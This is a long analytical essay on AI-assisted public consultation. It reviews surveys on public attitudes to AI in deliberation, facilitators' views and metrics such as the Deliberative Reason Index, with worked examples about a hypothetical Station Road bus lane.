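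*Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues, autumn 2026) shows how easily people can come to feel heard. Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues built VoicesView, a tool that finds and summarises what residents have said at city council meetings. They surveyed 72 people in Ann Arbor and Seattle, let them explore the tool, and sent them a nearly identical survey two days later. Participants actively used the tool for a median of about seven minutes.

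The share who agreed that their own voice is heard in local government decisions rose from 28% to 46%, although they had only read other people's comments and the study passed nothing new on to either council. The share who believed that commenters can influence the council hardly changed, going from 49% to 51%. Yan and colleagues suggest that people may feel the process is fairer when they see others voice concerns they share. That effect is worthwhile, but it means people can feel heard even when no official has read anything they wrote.

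The study had no comparison group, so part of the rise could come from answering the same questions twice. The share who knew their city's rule on what the public may speak about also rose, from 53% to 74%. That result is harder to explain away because the question has a right answer, unlike a question about whether people feel better informed. Organisers could use a similar test to check whether participants understood each other, by asking each side to write down the other side's main reason and then asking the other side whether it is correct.

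General statements make the problem worse. The Station Road slogan contradicts neither the passenger nor the shopkeeper, so both can feel included. The Declaration from We the People contained only widely approved propositions, so some participants may have felt represented because it left out what they would have objected to.

### A comparison that would separate the explanations

Suppose the council runs an AI-assisted consultation on Station Road and recruits 1,400 residents. It randomly assigns them to four groups of 350, pays everyone the same and surveys them all at the same times.

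| Group | Writes answers? | What they read at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full process | Yes | Statements that AI drew from the group's answers |
| Ready-made statements | Yes | General statements that organisers wrote before anyone answered |
| Readers | No | The same statements as the full-process group |
| Waiting list | No | Nothing until after the survey |

If people feel almost as well represented by the ready-made statements as by those drawn from their own answers, general wording explains most of the effect. If the readers feel as well represented as the full-process group, contributing made little difference. People on the waiting list can't judge statements they haven't seen, but their answers about whether residents' voices are heard provide a baseline.

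The council should also survey people who quit, and count those who don't reply as unknown instead of dropping them. Afterwards, it should tell the ready-made group what it did. This group resembles the members whose opinions Bakker and colleagues secretly withheld from their model in 2022.

With 350 people per group, the council would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 94% and 88%. We the People had a thousand more participants than this comparison would need.

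A harder test would be whether the shopkeeper still accepts the council's decision as fair if she loses. Political scientists call this losers' consent, and *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) considers how AI might strengthen it. A pleasant slogan can make her feel included in June but may not help her accept the bus lane when it opens in September.

Randomised trials of this kind are practical in real politics. The Institute for Democratic Engagement and Accountability's *Citizens are not apathetic—they're frustrated* describes trials in which researchers randomly assigned people to attend a town hall with their member of Congress or not. Attending increased people's trust in and approval of the member, even among supporters of the other party.

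### The "AI penalty" among people who have not taken part

For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked members of the public about AI before they had joined a deliberation. The survey ran from 11 to 18 February 2025 and covered 1,850 people in Germany, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. The researchers showed each respondent six tasks, drawn at random from a list of 12 that included summarising, fact-checking and translating. They randomly assigned three of the six to AI and three to humans.

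After each description, respondents imagined that they could join such a session and answered "how interested do you think you would be in doing so?" They also rated five statements about quality, such as "I trust this process". When AI did the task, interest was 0.30 points lower and the quality rating was 0.29 points lower. These gaps are small, at about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations respectively.

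The penalty depends heavily on what people already think of AI. It is 0.30 points for someone with average attitudes and grows by 0.13 with each extra point on the scale of perceived AI risk. By that estimate, the penalty is 0.56 for someone two points more worried than average and almost zero for someone two points less worried. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn that this could create a new divide in participation, separate from those of education and income.

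This is a further reason to doubt the satisfaction figures. If people who distrust AI are less likely to join, a survey of those who stay until the end will overstate how acceptable the tools are to the wider public. An organiser could balance the group by age, race and party and still miss this bias, unless recruiters also asked about attitudes to AI.

Respondents were especially reluctant to let AI summarise contributions, highlight and structure arguments, or aggregate opinions. They rated AI about the same as people for fact-checking. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not plan this comparison of tasks in advance, so it is more tentative than the overall penalty. The reluctance is still awkward for organisers, because sense-making is the most common use of AI in the OECD's collection of cases.

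The result seems to conflict with the Habermas Machine experiments, in which people preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's. But those participants had agreed to take part and were judging texts in front of them, while the Germans were judging a short description. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think experience with AI might make people more supportive, but point out that most people must decide whether to join before they have any. Their experiment also offered a human alternative to every AI task. In practice, a council may have nobody to read thousands of responses, and respondents might then prefer an AI summary to none.

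### Chatbots and the US Congress

Americans' answers also depend on the kind of technology described. *Constituent Engagement Survey Results* (Moses, Neblo and Minozzi, 2025) reports an Ohio State University survey of 1,001 US adults, conducted online between 20 August and 2 October 2025. A congressional subcommittee and the House's digital staff helped design the survey. Each question below went to a random half of the sample. Respondents said how likely they were to take part in an activity with their elected officials, and how effective they thought it was for letting members of Congress hear from people like them.

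| Activity | Very or somewhat likely | Very or somewhat unlikely | Very or somewhat effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online platform with public comments and votes | 65% | 27% | 56% |
| In-person town hall with an independent moderator | 61% | 30% | 68% |
| Online town hall | 58% | 36% | 58% |
| AI chatbot on a member's website | 31% | 56% | 21% |

More people were very unlikely to use the chatbot (42%) than were likely to use it at all. With about 500 respondents, the margin of error is roughly four and a half points, so a narrow majority was probably unlikely to use it.

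The survey is weak evidence about tools that score statements. A chatbot answers one person privately. The platform with comments and votes is much closer to Polis and was the most popular option in the table, but the question about it didn't mention AI. If it had said that software would summarise the comments and choose the winners, the German results suggest that interest would have been slightly lower. Moses and colleagues also caution that stated willingness indicates potential interest and doesn't predict what people will do.

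Familiarity with AI may not remove these doubts. In the VoicesView study, 70% of those who answered used a chatbot at least several times a week, yet ten of the 72 participants raised objections or set conditions. One asked for language that was "not politically twisted", and others wanted regulation or worried about losing human contact. Participants most often wanted information about local issues (23 people), followed by accurate, well-sourced claims (15) and a record of what the council decided and did (14). One wrote, "I want to know if public opinion shaped decisions", which an agreement score cannot show.

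### What facilitators want

Professional facilitators are less interested in speed than the tools' marketing suggests. In a study for Jigsaw, *Facilitation in the AI Era*, Beacock and Saltz (2025) interviewed 22 facilitators on six continents in February and March 2025. The interviewers asked the facilitators to react to ten product ideas, and several facilitators helped write the report, so the wishes it describes partly reflect what Jigsaw had in mind.

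Most saw more value in AI that makes new kinds of conversation possible than in AI that saves time. They made an exception for very large volumes of public input, where several called automatic sorting a breakthrough. In smaller discussions, they thought the slow work of listening and compromising often produced the result. One said that "attributes" are lost when people don't share the experience of finding an answer.

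Some facilitators also step in to stop a group from agreeing too soon. They add complications, play devil's advocate or ask people to think through an expert's claim. A mediator scored on consensus gain would lose points whenever these interventions lowered agreement.

Facilitators also wanted a live display of themes and disagreements, but warned that showing it to participants could steer them or reinforce tensions. They wanted clear, compelling reports, since a written report is expensive to produce and officials may not read it. The wish for compelling reports gives designers a reason to favour quotable text. Facilitators wanted participants to be able to endorse or challenge AI summaries, which would give participants a way to correct such text.

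WeVis, a Thai civic group, gathers public views on constitutional reform. It decided not to use AI summaries because it believes they favour the majority and let minority views disappear, according to People Powered's *AI is changing citizen participation*. Instead, it uses AI to help people navigate everything participants said.

### What officials and organisers want

Doug Gorman, the elected head of government in Warren County, which includes Bowling Green, told County News that the aim of the AI-powered town hall was to collect as many diverse ideas as possible and then see "what kind of consensus we could build" (*AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning*). He also welcomed the good news in the results, telling Google Cloud that in ordinary consultations "we never get the positive".

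According to Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning*, the software found 2,370 ideas with at least 80% agreement. That was 60% of all the ideas, so high agreement alone was little help in deciding which to fund.

Gorman picked out a priority, redeveloping the riverfront. The county used the results to open talks with the federal government about funding. It had already held many planning sessions on the riverfront, so the consultation partly gave it public support to cite for an existing plan. A short, popular finding is useful for that purpose even if it contains no new information.

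Organisers also advertise time saved. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* promises insights "in minutes rather than months". In Jigsaw's survey, local leaders estimated that they had saved an average of 28 working days, but nobody sorted the same ideas by hand to check. The estimate is also valid only if the leaders would otherwise have done that work, and some might have read only a sample or nothing. In the same survey, 90% of leaders said they better understood what the community wanted, and Apolitical adds that 96% found it easier to represent their community.

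We the People is explicitly meant to be heard beyond the process. Rasmussen wrote in his Townhall column that his institute exists to lift up the people's voice "so loudly that it cannot be ignored". Jigsaw's guide likewise advises organisers to communicate their key findings strategically. Neither goal requires vague statements, but a team choosing 27 lines for a national anniversary has good reason to prefer those that sound good read aloud.

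The guide suggests several ways to measure success, including participation, a sense of community connection and common ground. The Station Road slogan could do well on all of them. For organisers who want to inform policy, the guide also suggests counting how many proposals from the discussion a government carried out. Of the two, only the timed bus lane could add to that count.

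## Tools and measures that report disagreement

Political scientists have two established measures of deliberation that do not count agreement. The Discourse Quality Index scores how people talk, and the Deliberative Reason Index tests whether the policies people prefer fit the reasons they accept. More recently, researchers have built or proposed software that shows decision-makers what a group disagrees about.

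### Scoring how people talk

Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published the Discourse Quality Index in 2003 to study parliamentary debates. Coders score each speech on how well the speaker justifies a position, shows respect, engages with opposing views and contributes constructively. Two shopkeepers who oppose the Station Road bus lane could therefore get different scores for reasons unrelated to agreement. The one who calls the lane idiotic would score low, while the one who explains that her delivery comes at eight, and adds that she understands why passengers need faster buses, would score high.

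The scores are hard to interpret on their own. Bächtiger and Lindell's *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites* notes that researchers had set no threshold for high or low quality, and uses a best-practice case as a benchmark instead. *How Deliberation Happens*, by Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), adds that the index measures good procedure but not whether people weigh all the relevant considerations. A group could exchange polite, well-argued speeches without anyone taking in what the others said.

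### Testing whether preferences fit reasons

The Deliberative Reason Index measures meta-consensus, the shared understanding of a dispute that Niemeyer and Dryzek proposed as an alternative to consensus. Before and after a discussion, each participant privately rates about 20 to 40 statements about the issue and ranks a handful of policy options. For every pair of participants, researchers calculate how closely the two agree on the statements and, separately, on the options. The gap between these two numbers should be small, so two people should disagree about what to do roughly as much as they disagree about the issue.

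Suppose three Station Road residents rank four considerations and four options, with 1 as the highest rank. Their views on the considerations stay the same, but two of them rerank the options after the discussion.

| | Passenger | Shopkeeper | Taxi driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Considerations** | | | |
| Late buses make people miss work | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Shops need morning deliveries | 2 | 1 | 2 |
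| Shops would lose customers | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Less traffic would clean the air | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **Options, before → after** | | | |
| Permanent bus lane | 1 → 1 | 4 → 3 | 4 → 4 |
| Timed bus lane | 2 → 2 | 3 → 1 | 2 → 1 |
| Priority for buses at traffic lights | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 |
| No change | 4 → 4 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 2 |

The index measures agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. For *n* items without ties, the formula is:

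ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

The passenger and the shopkeeper rank each of the four considerations one place apart, so their correlation is 1 − 6 × 4 / 60 = 0.6. Before the discussion, however, they rank the options in opposite order, which gives a correlation of −1 and a gap of 1.6 between the two.

| Pair | Considerations | Options before | Gap before | Options after | Gap after |
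|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger and shopkeeper | 0.6 | −1.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Passenger and taxi driver | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Shopkeeper and taxi driver | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The group's score is:

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap)

The average gap falls from 0.8 to 0.07, so the score rises from −0.6 to 0.87. The passenger and the taxi driver still disagree, but no more than you would expect from their views of the issue. The shopkeeper and the taxi driver agree less than before, which would lower an agreement score but raises this one, because they had been closer on the options than on the considerations.

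### What the index has shown in real assemblies

In one Australian citizens' jury, 12 residents considered what to do with the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. Their options ranged from paving the road to closing it. Niemeyer and colleagues found that before deliberation, the jurors agreed fairly well on the considerations but not on the options, and the index was −0.07. The researchers blame this mismatch on misleading claims by both environmental and development interests. After deliberation, the index was 0.49.

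This was an extreme case. Across 19 forums, the index rose in 16. Taking part raised it by about 0.11 on average, and most groups score between 0 and 1. In a Swedish study, the index rose in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only answered the surveys. Scores improved most where participants had first worked out their own rules for the discussion, and longer forums did no better than shorter ones.

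These results are good evidence that discussion can bring preferences into line with reasons. The comparisons between forums are weaker evidence because the researchers did not randomly assign forums to designs. The main analysis includes only 387 of the 722 participants, and information alone can also raise the index somewhat.

Nobody appears to have used the index on the Habermas Machine. *The Deliberative Deficit* suggests doing so, because it could help show whether participants had worked through their differences or the machine had merely produced wording they could all accept.

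### Finding the conflict

KITA AI is a prototype that reports a failure to agree as a result in its own right. In Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, researchers from the United Nations University, AI Singapore and the University of Pretoria describe how it simulates a policy debate:

1. A language model proposes a list of stakeholders, each with a background and a set of values, or the user supplies one.
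2. AI agents play the stakeholders and make proposals, with reasons. An objection must quote the argument it attacks, and it counts as conceded if nobody answers it.
3. Software maps which arguments attack which, and works out which proposals survive.
4. Separate report programs assess the proposals by different standards, such as a philosophical tradition or the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

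On Station Road, the output might keep both the timed lane and the permanent lane as options and describe whom each would hurt. That would be more useful to the council than a slogan both sides accept. But if nobody puts a wheelchair user on the list, later steps cannot recover the missing view. The rule about unanswered objections also means an agent can lose a point because the model overlooked the objection.

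Mayoral-Macau and colleagues tried the system on new scenarios, on past policy debates with web searches restricted to earlier dates, and on altered versions of past debates. They publish no figures on how well it did. They also warn officials not to treat its output as a consultation of the population. A useful test would compare its list of conflicts with those a real assembly raised.

Other software looks for conflict in what people said. In *Extracting Value, Value Tension, and Points of Agreement From Deliberation*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Singh (2026) used three small language models to find the values in a transcript, the conflicts between those values, and the points of agreement. Two annotators did the same task separately, then agreed on a reference list. The test used six artificial transcripts about public safety.

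Singh scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most of the items on the reference list and adds few others. The best combination of model and instructions scored 0.576. The two annotators scored only 0.50 against each other, so people also disagree about what counts as a value or a conflict. Based on the published counts, if the reference list contained only items that at least one annotator had found, the first annotator would score about 0.94 against it and the second about 0.57, almost the same as the best model.

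Conflicts between values were the hardest to find. When Singh refined the instructions using British parliamentary debates and a fourth model, the final F1 was 0.17 for value conflicts, 0.35 for points of agreement and 0.46 for values. The model often labelled one person weighing two options as a dispute between people. Larger current models would probably do better, but organisers shouldn't rely on another model to check whether they do. An AI judge gave every combination at least 4.5 out of 5, and its ranking was almost unrelated to the F1 ranking.

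### Letting people object, and letting them hear reasons

Participants can often tell whether a text misrepresents them, if they have a way to object. Zaghouani proposes that each draft include a line about unresolved value conflicts, and that software trace every clause of a group statement to the contributions behind it. To check a link, the software removes a contribution, regenerates the clause and compares it with the original.

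Zaghouani gives the example of 200 people discussing urban transport, 12 of whom want better disability access. The draft promises "inclusive design". One of the 12 objects that this leaves out their main point, which was a requirement for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The software offers three new versions of the clause, and she picks one. Each person normally gets three such challenges per round, and members of small groups get more, by this formula:

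challenges allowed = 3 + 2 × (1 − the group's share of participants)

The 12 make up 6% of participants, so each would get 4.88. But Zaghouani suggests that participants should be able to force the group to reconsider a whole statement only if at least 20% of them object. That would take 40 people if all 200 were active, so the 12 could correct a clause on their own but would need 28 others to block the statement.

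The proposed system is only a design. Zaghouani estimates that a trial with 750 people would cost $11,000 to $15,000. The trial would include versions without the tracing or the challenges, to test whether each is worth the effort.

The Agora experiment took a simpler approach and let students hear the reasons behind opposing views while they wrote. In the text analysis, students who could hear the interviewees acknowledged opposing views more often than those who could not. If one student were picked at random from each group, the student with access to the interviews would have the higher score about three times in four. This large effect remained statistically significant after Ravi and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. Students with access to the interviews also rated their understanding of other people higher, at 5.6 versus 4.7 on a seven-point scale.

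The interviews made no clear difference to how well students justified their proposals. The full version added recordings, written summaries and personal profiles all at once, so the comparison can't show which of them helped. A language model scored the statements, after its scores on 12 of them agreed well with those of two people. The students were 19 on average and took part in one session, so the study doesn't show whether older residents would respond the same way or whether the effect would last.

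### How people could game these measures

The formula for Agora's quality score shows how cheap a display of open-mindedness can be. For a valid statement, it is:

quality = 1/3 × (specificity / 3) + 1/3 × (justification / 2) + 1/3 × acknowledgement

Acknowledging another view adds a third of a point, the same as moving from no clear stance to a detailed policy. "Some people worry about deliveries, but Station Road should work for everyone" could therefore score 0.33. The timed-lane proposal, which specifies hours and a review, could get the same score if the scorer found no reasons or opposing views in it.

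AI agents can also give reasons and be courteous without much effect on anyone's thinking. *The Deliberative Deficit* reports 1,980 simulated runs with groups of five agents, using models from late 2025. An automated version of the Discourse Quality Index scored the agents' discussions at 2.94 out of 4, almost the same as the 2.98 for a European deliberative poll. But even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, the agents' Deliberative Reason Index rose by only 0.03, compared with 0.10 in human assemblies. An organiser who used only the Discourse Quality Index would think the agents deliberated about as well as people.

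Assigning agents opposing outlooks has a similar weakness. In a smaller trial, researchers drew these outlooks from real participants' answers. The agents started further apart than people do, but the Deliberative Reason Index did not improve. KITA AI also assigns outlooks, so the amount of conflict in its reports depends partly on who chose them. Zaghouani likewise warns that organisers could use diversity scores to make a process look inclusive when it is not.

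The Deliberative Reason Index is harder to fake, but it can still be faked. If all three Station Road residents copied the same answers, every correlation would be 1 and the group would get a perfect score. Private surveys reduce the pressure to conform, but they do not stop people from coordinating. Organisers also influence the score by choosing what the survey lists. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* stresses that the lists of considerations and preferences must be complete. If the list of considerations omits the low railway bridge, a resident who rejects the lane because of the bridge will look inconsistent.

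The score can rise because dissenters leave. In one forum on climate change, the strongest sceptics behaved strategically when decision-makers attended, then walked out once they saw they would not win. The score improved after they left. Organisers should therefore report who dropped out and calculate the earlier score both with and without them.

The free software package *deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026) offers another check by calculating how often a score at least as high would arise by chance. It includes both the original formula and an adjusted version, so organisers should choose one before they see the results.

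These measures are safest when used to diagnose a discussion after it ends. If a funder required a minimum score, organisers would have a reason to pick easy topics and agreeable participants. *The Deliberative Deficit* similarly warns that using its own tests as pass/fail requirements would change what counts as good deliberation.

### What a council can do with a disagreement

A report that ends in disagreement is useful if it identifies what kind remains. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), a paper on people working with AI agents, recommends inquiry for uncertain facts, deliberation for competing proposals and possibly negotiation for conflicting interests. It also mentions disagreements about values but gives no separate remedy for them. In a democracy, the natural remedy is a decision by people whom voters can vote out.

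| What remains in dispute on Station Road | Type | What the council could do |
|---|---|---|
| Would the lane cost the shops customers? | Fact | Run a trial and count customers before and during it |
| Is a timed lane better than priority at the lights? | Proposals | Cost both and ask residents to compare them |
| Who pays if trade falls? | Interests | Negotiate a loading bay or temporary rent relief |
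| How much lost trade would faster buses justify? | Values | Have councillors vote and explain their choice |

Software might help to sort the disputes. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) compares the reasoning and the conclusions of several AI agents, and treats similar reasoning with different conclusions as the strongest sign of a conflict over values. The Deliberative Reason Index would give the same pattern a low score for inconsistency. The two can be reconciled if the survey asks about values as well as facts, because people who weigh punctual buses and surviving shops differently would no longer appear to agree on the considerations. If the survey leaves values out, a low score could reflect a real conflict that the questions missed.

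The council should also check that the options are clear, for instance by testing them on specific cases as DELTA does. Otherwise, residents may seem to disagree about a bus lane when they have only read "reasonable hours" differently.

Officials can misuse a report of disagreement too. They can order another study of a question that is about values, or say that residents were divided and do what they had planned anyway. One safeguard is for the council to announce before a trial what result would change its decision. It might promise to keep the timed lane if buses run at least five minutes faster and shop takings fall by less than 3%. Shopkeepers who think 3% is too much, or passengers who think five minutes is too strict, could then argue for a different number before the trial starts.
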